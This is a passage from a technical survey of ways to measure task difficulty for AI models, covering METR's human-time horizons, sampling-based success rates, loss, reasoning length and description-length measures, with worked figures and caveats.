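Sun and colleagues tested whether their difficulty estimates depended on any one model by leaving out each of the 12 in turn. The new estimates all correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher. However, each new fit shared 11 models with the original, so the test can't show which problems would be hard for a different set of models. Kordi and colleagues ran a more useful check on models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used to estimate difficulty. These models' accuracy also fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest, which suggests that the order carries over at least to newer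 models of a similar kind.

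## Is the time a person needs a good scale of difficulty?

A fitted difficulty of 0.5 means little outside the dataset and the group of solvers that produced it. Human completion time, which is how long a person with stated skills takes to finish a task, uses a more familiar unit, since most people have some idea of what a professional can do in an hour. Researchers can also time a task before any model attempts it, so human times, like grade levels, don't depend on models' results.

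The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks and used the results to define an AI system's time horizon. This is the time people need for tasks that the system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The system itself usually works for much less time.

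### How METR times people

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single decisions to projects of several days:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
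| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The people METR times, called baseliners, are professionals in these fields with about five years' experience on average, and most attended highly ranked universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can, but they know little or nothing about the project beforehand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

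A task's time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors estimated on METR's website that ordinary means would be about 25% higher.

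METR counts only successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR says it leaves out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But leaving them out also favours fast workers. If two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after six, METR's rule gives a time of about 2.4 hours.

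Seven machine-learning tasks have no natural end because the goal is to get the best result possible. Kwa and colleagues set the length of these tasks at eight hours and count an AI system as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Another 21 tasks had no human timings, so researchers estimated their length.

METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rules out the most obvious way to make a task longer without making it harder, but a single task can still consist mostly of routine work. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks would take a person 12 days without a break at one move per second.

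### From human times to time horizons

To find a system's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is a task's human time, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\ln h-\ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

When *t* equals *h*, this is 50%. Setting it to 80% gives (*t*/*h*)ᵇ = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is

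$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

For a system with *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to *b* between about 0.8 and 1.

If *b* ln *h* is the system's ability and *b* ln *t* is the task's difficulty, the formula is the Rasch curve from item response theory, except that the difficulties come from the time a person needs and not from the solvers' results. With *b* = 1, each doubling of that time adds 0.69 units of difficulty. Because difficulty depends only on time in this formula, two tasks that take a person equally long must have the same difficulty.

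METR's standard method also gives each system its own slope, so the ranking of two systems can depend on the success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 3 has an 80% horizon of 57 minutes. It looks weaker than the system above at 50% but stronger at 80%. In March 2026, METR found that a single slope for all systems gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fit. With a single slope, the ranking is the same at every success rate.

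Other curves are possible too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which studies problems that people usually solve by writing a program, also tries exponential decay. This assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, like the constant risk per step discussed earlier. For a 50% horizon of two hours, the two curves give:

| Human time | METR's curve (*b* = 1) | Exponential decay |
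|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

The curves differ most on long tasks, which are also the least common. On the Project Euler problems, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both curves.

The choice of curve can give a system a shorter horizon for a better record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, despite occasional failures on very short tasks. When METR changed the model's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve can take longer to drop to 50%. Because of effects like this, small differences between systems' horizons shouldn't be taken seriously.

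### How accurate are the times?

Single timings are very noisy. By comparing people who had completed the same task, METR concluded that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, so a task timed at one hour could easily take 20 minutes or three hours. For estimates by researchers, the factor is four.

Averaging helps. If errors are independent and symmetric on a log scale, as METR assumes, the average of four successful timings is within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases. The benefit for an easy-to-hard study is considerable. Suppose researchers call tasks under an hour easy and longer ones hard. The chance that a task with a true length of two hours ends up in the easy group is:

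| Source of the recorded time | Chance of the wrong group |
|---|---|
| Four successful timings | 4% |
| One successful timing | 19% |
| A researcher's estimate | 25% |

Noise in the recorded times also inflates the best systems' horizons, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's correction for this lowers these systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is plausible.

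Accounting for failed attempts has the opposite effect. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that it raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Applying only one of these corrections would be a mistake, and nobody knows how close they come to cancelling out.

The choice of people matters even more than these errors. Kwa and colleagues had contractors who were new to METR's code fix issues in it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. An issue that took a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor three hours. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than expected from the maintainers' times, which makes sense because the systems were also new to the code.

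If contractors always took ten times longer than maintainers, the order of tasks would stay the same and every horizon would be ten times longer. But learning an unfamiliar codebase adds a similar amount of time to every task, which increases the time for short tasks by the largest factor. If the learning takes an hour, two tasks that take a maintainer five minutes and five hours would take a contractor 65 minutes and six hours, so the ratio between them would fall from 60 to about 5.5.

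This may explain a discrepancy in the original paper. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. By these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates understate the time a newcomer would need, particularly on the easier issues. If so, the same improvement in a model would span a larger ratio of estimated times, making the doubling time shorter.

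Growth rates are otherwise robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant that ErnestScribbler tried, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this is untested. That would compress the upper part of the scale and could change the doubling time too.

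### Does human time predict difficulty for AI?

Human time is a good scale of difficulty across METR's whole suite. In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. But the times ranged from a second to 30 hours, and a fit over such a wide range is weak evidence about whether a 20-minute task is harder than a five-minute one.

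Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at this more closely, using 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with log human time, they let the data determine the shape. In their main model, the difficulty of a task *i* that takes people a time *Tᵢ* is

$$\text{difficulty}_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

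Here *f* is a flexible curve that can't go down. The family effect covers what similar tasks have in common, and the task effect covers what is specific to one task. They estimated the curve, both effects and each system's ability together from the systems' successes and failures.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people 20 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take people 3 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

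This would spoil an easy-to-hard study that trained on tasks of 2 to 10 minutes and tested on tasks of 15 to 30 minutes. The hard tasks would take people several times longer but would be about as difficult for the model, so SGR would probably be close to 100%, as it is with random difficulty ratings.

The flat stretch is probably real for these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves on some families of tasks and tested them on others. In all 12 comparisons, the curves predicted better on average than the straight line. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which the flat stretch matters most. An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found little curvature, but it assumed a straight line to begin with. It is unknown whether other collections of tasks have a flat stretch, or have one in the same place.

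Both analyses found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the curve predicts success rates not far from 50% on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted a task repeatedly, the results were all the same in 83% of cases. If human time were all that mattered and the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

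This variation is a serious problem when the suite is small. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a crucial part of the original scale contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person one to two hours, but on none that take two to four. METR's fit gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Replacing a few tasks could have changed this result substantially.

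Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' fitted abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to show accurately which systems are more capable and by how much, but its labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy.

### Time outside software

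Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, depending on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to work other than software. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. A system with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. People find buttons and read menus without effort, so the time they need doesn't reflect how hard this is for a model.

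A newer example is *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a set of 108 office, creative and technical tasks that require working across websites and programs, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system tested in June 2026, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The older Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 88% on tasks of 1.6 hours, assuming *b* = 1.

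Some of this gap comes from strict scoring. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit when partial successes counted. It still had particular trouble with information that arrived midway through a task or that it had to infer from old records. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents often fail on tasks people find easy and complete almost none of the longest ones. Time therefore gives some information about difficulty, but far from enough to compare an office task with a programming task.

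In some fields, the time a person needs may be a very poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it. This is weaker evidence against using time, because price is only a rough stand-in for hours.

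Pooling different fields on one time scale is therefore risky. A study that put all tasks under ten minutes in the easy group might train on some of the computer-use tasks that are hardest for the model. If the researchers sorted the tasks within each field separately, a constant difference between fields would not cause this problem.

### Tasks too long to time

The original tasks soon became too easy for AI systems. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The larger suite helped only briefly, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

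The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer software tasks and open-ended ones that require judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and the length of tasks the best systems can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

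Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Researchers had estimated about one in eight of the times in the original suite, and 29% of those in the 228-task version were figures supplied by experts. The amount of work required is an obvious obstacle to timing longer tasks. The original timings took 2,529 hours. Having four people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks would take about 8,000 hours, and many of the attempts would probably fail.

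The upper end of the scale uses estimates instead of timings, so it is an expert rating expressed in hours. If estimates for week-long tasks are as accurate as METR found for shorter ones, a task rated at 40 hours has a one-in-five chance of taking less than 10 hours or more than 160. The estimates could also be less accurate than that, because METR could measure the error only on tasks that somebody had completed under timed conditions, and an estimate for a task that nobody has finished can't be checked.

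Cotra, who works at METR, has a more basic doubt about whether time is a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. A month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can work on at once, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. A system that can reliably do each part of the long project might therefore manage the whole with good planning and records, in which case the project would be little harder than its hardest part. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a large project well can itself take months.

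A METR colleague of Cotra's has suggested using the calendar time that a large team would need instead. A project that ten people can finish in a week by working separately would then count as one week of work rather than ten. A proof that one mathematician has to think about for a year would still count as a year. Team time would exclude some of the work that makes a task longer but not harder, but researchers can hardly hire whole teams to measure it, so they would have to estimate it too.

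Even accurate times would not make METR's tasks representative of ordinary work. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind from data the companies published. The results were about 16 and 9 minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. These comparisons involve different tasks and ways of judging success, so they don't show that METR timed its own tasks wrongly.

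### Using time to separate easy from hard

The main attraction of human time for an easy-to-hard study is its range. A scale from one second to 30 hours covers almost 17 doublings, whereas the MATH dataset has five levels. The units also make results easier to interpret. A finding that a model trained on 15-minute tasks does well on four-hour tasks would mean more to most readers than a finding about generalization from level 2 to level 5.

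The time a person needs also roughly determines the cost of a label when someone has to do the task to produce it. In a day, a professional could produce about 50 reference solutions to nine-minute tasks but only one to an eight-hour task. Easy-to-hard training is meant to help where labels are expensive, so splitting tasks by time matches the practical problem more closely than splitting them by number of reasoning steps.

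However, METR's studies don't test easy-to-hard generalization, because they evaluate finished models and don't train any on short tasks only. A model's horizon may have grown because its developer trained it on longer tasks, so a rising horizon isn't evidence of transfer from short tasks.

The suite is also a poor fit for such an experiment. It has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a success rate near 50% on those tasks has a standard error of about nine percentage points, even if the tasks are unrelated. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and METR asks developers not to train on them. SWE-bench Verified is public and has time estimates, but those estimates assume some familiarity with the code.

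A study that measures difficulty by time would do best to stay within one field, time the same kind of people, and leave a wide gap between easy and hard tasks. On tasks like METR's, it could train on those under 30 minutes and test on those over two hours, which would keep the flat stretch on one side of the split. With this fourfold gap, the chance of recording a 30-minute task as taking more than two hours is about 4% if one person is timed on it once and about 9% if a researcher estimates the time.

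## What do a model's own success rate, loss and reasoning length show?

Timing people can take thousands of hours, but a language model can attempt a short problem dozens of times in minutes. Many researchers therefore measure difficulty with the model they are studying or a weaker one. They count how often it succeeds, check the probability it assigns to the correct answer, or measure how much reasoning it writes.

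### How many attempts are enough?

Researchers estimate a model's success rate on a problem by sampling *k* answers and dividing the number of correct ones by *k*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, labels a problem hard if all *k* answers are wrong, easy if all are right, and medium otherwise.

If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, then

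$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ attempts fail}) = (1-p)^k$$

If a model's true success rate on a problem is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 18 percentage points with eight attempts and 12.5 with 16. At low rates, the bigger risk is seeing no successes. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so a problem that looks unsolvable may only need more attempts.

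| True success rate | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 128 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 28% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Almost never |

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may fail all eight attempts at a problem that it would very probably solve within 256. For example, if the model's true success rate is 2%, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts and a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

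Studies disagree about how common such problems are. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), 19% of the problems still unsolved after eight attempts were solved by the sixteenth. Only 0.4% of the remaining problems were solved by the twenty-fourth attempt, and no more were solved by the thirty-second. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that the set of unsolved problems hardly changes once the sample is large enough.

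In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, however, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that the open model Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times each. The model solved 19% of them when given another 128 attempts per problem. The results are compatible, because a few extra attempts rarely reveal a very low success rate. At a true rate of 0.2%, eight more attempts have less than a 2% chance of producing a success, so the list of unsolved problems can look stable even when many more attempts would shorten it.

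### The conditions behind a success rate

A success rate also depends on how researchers run the model. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, varied the number of tokens that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b could write per answer. They used mathematics problems that a smaller model didn't always solve. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b failed on every attempt from 33% to 11%, because many of the seemingly hard problems just needed more tokens.

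The prompt can affect a model's success rate even more. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems on which every attempt had failed without reaching the token limit. For each one, they wrote an easier subproblem, checked that it didn't give away the original answer, and put it in the prompt with its solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average success rate rose from 0% to 47%. Resampling alone could hardly have produced such a large rise.

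Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also affects the measured success rate. At a temperature of zero, repeated attempts are nearly identical, so they provide little information about the success rate. Labiad and colleagues found that an earlier study had made repeated sampling look weak by restricting the randomness. Tools can affect the measurement just as much, as with the Tower of Hanoi. A study should therefore report the prompt, temperature, tools and token limit along with the number of attempts.

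Even a well-measured success rate may leave many problems tied. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers from gpt-oss-120b to each of about 78,000 mathematics problems. The model solved most of the problems every time and never solved 6% of them. Only 12% had mixed results, so the success rate sorted the other 88% into just two groups, always solved and never solved.

### Loss and confidence

A model's probabilities can separate problems that its right and wrong answers can't. The usual measure is the loss on the correct answer:

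$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})$$

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 10%, it is 2.3. Researchers need only one pass through the model to compute this, but they do need the answer key. (Learnability measures use how loss falls as a model sees more training data.)

Loss and success can rank problems differently. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the correct option on one multiple-choice question and 20% to each of the other three options. It picks the correct option, with a loss of 0.92. On a second question, it assigns 45% to the correct option and 50% to a wrong one. It picks the wrong option, but the loss is only 0.80, so the question it got wrong looks easier by loss.

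Poor calibration makes this worse. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes/no questions in both law and physics, but gives its answers a probability of 95% in law and 70% in physics. Its loss is then 0.05 in law and 0.36 in physics when it is right, and 3.0 in law and 1.2 in physics when it is wrong. Judged by loss, the law questions it gets right look easier than the physics questions it gets right, and the law questions it gets wrong look harder than the physics questions it gets wrong, although the model is equally accurate in both subjects. If the model were overconfident to the same degree in every subject, yes/no questions would keep their order and only the gaps between their losses would change.

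Models often misjudge their own abilities in this way, which is one reason Kordi and colleagues pooled the results of many models.

Written answers cause further problems because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A ten-token answer with 90% on every token has a total probability of only 35%. The model may also divide its probability between equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Averaging this probability over many samples of the reasoning gives the success rate again, and takes about as much compute as measuring the success rate directly.

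### Do models write more on harder problems?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers can measure its length without an answer key. If length tracked difficulty, researchers could use it to estimate the difficulty even of problems that nobody has solved.

The best-known evidence comes from de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They found that the length of a model's reasoning predicts how long people take, both within a type of task and between types. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the seven types of problem they used. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and puzzles in which one infers a rule from coloured grids took the most. (The grid puzzles come from a test called ARC, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions.)

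Later studies made similar comparisons. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two models on six of the tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people on 160 short stories. Given the beginning and end of a story, they had to choose which of two events better explained what happened in between. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed existing data, including the grid puzzles. The correlations between length and human time were:

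| Study | Problems | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues, figures from Hu and Wang | Seven types | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 on average within a type, 0.97 between types |
| Hu and Wang | Six types | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 0.24 to 0.91 within a type |
| Arthur | Short stories | Seven reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Wang | Grid puzzles | Five reasoning models | 0.16 to 0.30 |

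The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven points and partly reflects that grid puzzles take longer than sums. Easy-to-hard studies usually sort problems of one type, and the correlations within a type are much lower. Arthur's figures also exclude the effect of text length, which by itself correlated with human time at 0.67. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested 50 items built from made-up words. o4-mini's reasoning tended to be longer on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match across reasoning models.

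The correlation is weak partly because of noise. When Arthur averaged the reasoning length over 25 runs with some randomness, the correlation for gpt-oss-20b rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The estimate settled after 19 runs.

Models also tend to reason at greater length when they fail. On the grid puzzles, Wang found that models' reasoning was about twice as long when the answer was wrong. People who solved a puzzle, by contrast, typically spent longer on it than those who failed it. In tests of reasoning about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that errors cluster among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex test. A long response may therefore mean that the problem requires many steps or that the model got stuck.

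This could also explain part of a more favourable result in *GIM* (2026), which averaged token counts over all the models tested on a new benchmark. The average rose roughly exponentially with difficulty, but the difficulty estimates came from models' successes and failures. If models write more when they fail, token counts and estimated difficulty will correlate even if length adds no information of its own.

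Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. When they made gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, for less time or not at all, its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models may have learned from their training data to write more on certain problems. This is a good argument against treating reasoning length as effort, but length can still measure difficulty if it puts problems in the right order, whatever the reason.

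Vankov and colleagues also found that the model wrote about as much for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, which take people longer. That comparison used only 12 problems. In 47 of Hu and Wang's 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic, the models wrote more for the harder kind.

If reasoning length comes from training, it may measure difficulty least reliably on unfamiliar problems. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model on records of a search algorithm finding paths through mazes, so they knew how many steps each maze required. The length of the model's reasoning roughly followed the number of steps on mazes like those in training but was unrelated to it on some other types. On 100 grids without walls, the model found a valid path only five times, and it sometimes wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. This model learned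 by copying a search procedure, unlike DeepSeek-R1, so large reasoning models may do better. Still, hard test problems often differ from the training data, and easy-to-hard studies most need a reliable measure of difficulty for those problems.

### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

In an easy-to-hard experiment, a weaker model can stand in for the people who label the easy problems. Problems count as easy if the weaker model gets them right and hard if it gets them wrong. Researchers can widen the gap between the stand-in and the model they are training by choosing a weaker stand-in.

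Burns and colleagues trained models of increasing size from the GPT-4 family on correct labels and tested each one on other items from the same dataset. They defined an item's difficulty as the amount of compute used to train the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. For example, if the first, third and fourth of four models are right but the second is wrong, the item gets the third model's value.

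They then trained models only on items below a difficulty cut-off, using the same number of training items for each cut-off. Accuracy on a fixed test set generally rose as they allowed harder training items, although large models often did well after training on easy ones. All the labels were correct, so label noise can't explain the lower accuracy after training on easier data.

Lucky guesses can make items look easier than they are on this measure. Burns and colleagues turned every question into a yes/no decision, so four models guessing independently have a one in 16 chance of all being right, which would put the item in the easiest group. A more serious problem is that people and models often fail on different items, as Li and colleagues found with exam questions.

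### Selecting training problems by success rate

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured a model's success rate in order to choose training problems for that same model. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K problem at a temperature of 1. They then trained the model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth. Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose by the following number of percentage points:

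| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 27 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 | 24 | 39 | 35 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 39 | 40 | 39 |

The hardest problems helped most, but they beat a random selection by at most five points. More strikingly, three of the models gained little from the easiest problems.

The training method explains much of this. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. For Qwen3-4B, the easiest problems produced mixed results in 4% of training steps, compared with 34% for the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B was initially weaker and had mixed results on its easiest problems 21% of the time. It gained almost as much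 from them as from the hardest.

These results are therefore weak evidence about whether what models learn from easy problems transfers to hard ones, because the stronger models learned hardly anything from the easy problems. The "hardest" problems can't all have been impossible for the models, or the models would have learned just as little from them. With five attempts, a model fails every time on 17% of the problems that it has a 30% chance of solving.

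Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on the much harder AIME contest only when it was trained on the hardest problems. However, the test had 15 questions, and the number solved rose from five to six.

### Labels that change with the model

The main objection to all these measures is that the labels change with the model. When Lu and colleagues switched to a different model but kept the same problems and token limit, 32% of the problems moved between "never", "sometimes" and "always" solved. In Labiad and colleagues' tests, the number of MATH problems that a model failed 100 times in a row fell from 493 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 178 for the largest. Training has the same effect, so a problem that is hard at the start of an experiment may be easy by the end. Researchers can keep the labels fixed by always using the same reference model, but those labels will become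 less informative about newer models.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, argue that human results provide a more stable label. They took problems and difficulty scores from Easy2Hard-Bench and gave the problems to 60 models. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, before it began to answer. They then trained linear probes, which predict difficulty from a weighted sum of these numbers, and tested them on other problems. The best probe for each dataset had these rank correlations with the difficulty scores:

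| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC and other mathematics contests | Contestants | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming contests | Contestants | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 |

They also trained new probes at each step while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. The probes for the mathematics contests stayed about as accurate or improved, but those for GSM8K lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers.

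The study shows that a model's activations, before it tries to solve contest problems, contain a lot of information about how hard people find them. A model doesn't need much mathematical ability for this, since a probe on one with only half a billion parameters reached 0.84. The probes may be detecting the topic, the wording or signs of which contest a problem came from.

The evidence against model-derived labels is weaker, because the two kinds of label come from different datasets. The contests cover a wider range of difficulty than GSM8K, and a wider range usually raises correlations. The GSM8K scores also come from models that Ding and colleagues selected to agree with human judgments, so they aren't purely model-derived. None of them is the success rate of the model that Lugoloobi and Russell were probing. The result for reinforcement learning comes mainly from one run of one small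 model. A fairer test would compare labels based on contestants' results with labels based on each model's own success rate, using the same contest problems for both.

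## Can difficulty be defined by how hard an answer is to learn?

A model's success rate can change with further training. Some researchers instead measure how much training a family of models needs to get an item right. An item that models answer correctly after five training examples counts as easy, and one they still get wrong after 900 counts as hard.

### The cost of sending the labels

Minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed to transmit a dataset's labels with a model that learns as it goes. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, describe a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have all the questions and identical copies of an untrained model, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends the first label, both train their copies on it, Alice sends the second, and so on. The more probable the model already considers a label, the fewer bits Alice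 needs to send it:

$$\text{description length} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(\text{label}_n \mid \text{input}_n, \text{earlier examples})$$

Four yes/no items might cost the following:

| Item | Earlier labels | Probability of the correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The total is 2.21 bits, compared with 4 bits for guessing. If the model had given the fourth label a probability of 0.1 instead, that label alone would have accounted for 3.3 bits of a total of 5.4, which is worse than guessing.

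Retraining after every label would take too much computing, so Perez and colleagues retrain only after each of several blocks. They score the first 64 labels as if the model were guessing, make each later block larger than the one before, and average over five runs with different random orders.

Description length is shorter when a model learns quickly, a difference that final accuracy can hide. Perez and colleagues measured description length on HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. Marking helpful paragraphs for the model shortened the description of the answers. Some earlier studies had found little benefit from breaking up such questions. Perez and colleagues think this is partly because those studies measured performance only after training on all the data, when models reach a similar loss with or without help.

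However, a high description length can mean either that the labels take a lot of learning or that there is nothing to learn. Suppose someone labels 1,000 yes/no items by tossing a coin. Encoding the labels takes about 1,000 bits, and training doesn't reduce that number. In a second dataset of the same size, the number of bits needed per label falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the model learns the rule, for a total of about 500 bits. The first dataset has the longer description even though it contains nothing for the model to learn.

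Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate these two parts in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their "epiplexity" is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A simple estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, which is roughly 0 bits for the coin tosses and 500 for the second dataset. The estimate still depends on the learner, because a pattern too complex for one model to find looks random to that model.

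### Datasets, rules and single items

"Description length" can also refer to a rule for answering questions, in which case it means the number of bits needed to write the rule down. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study an idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If the correct rule takes *L* bits and the learner has seen *n* correctly labelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

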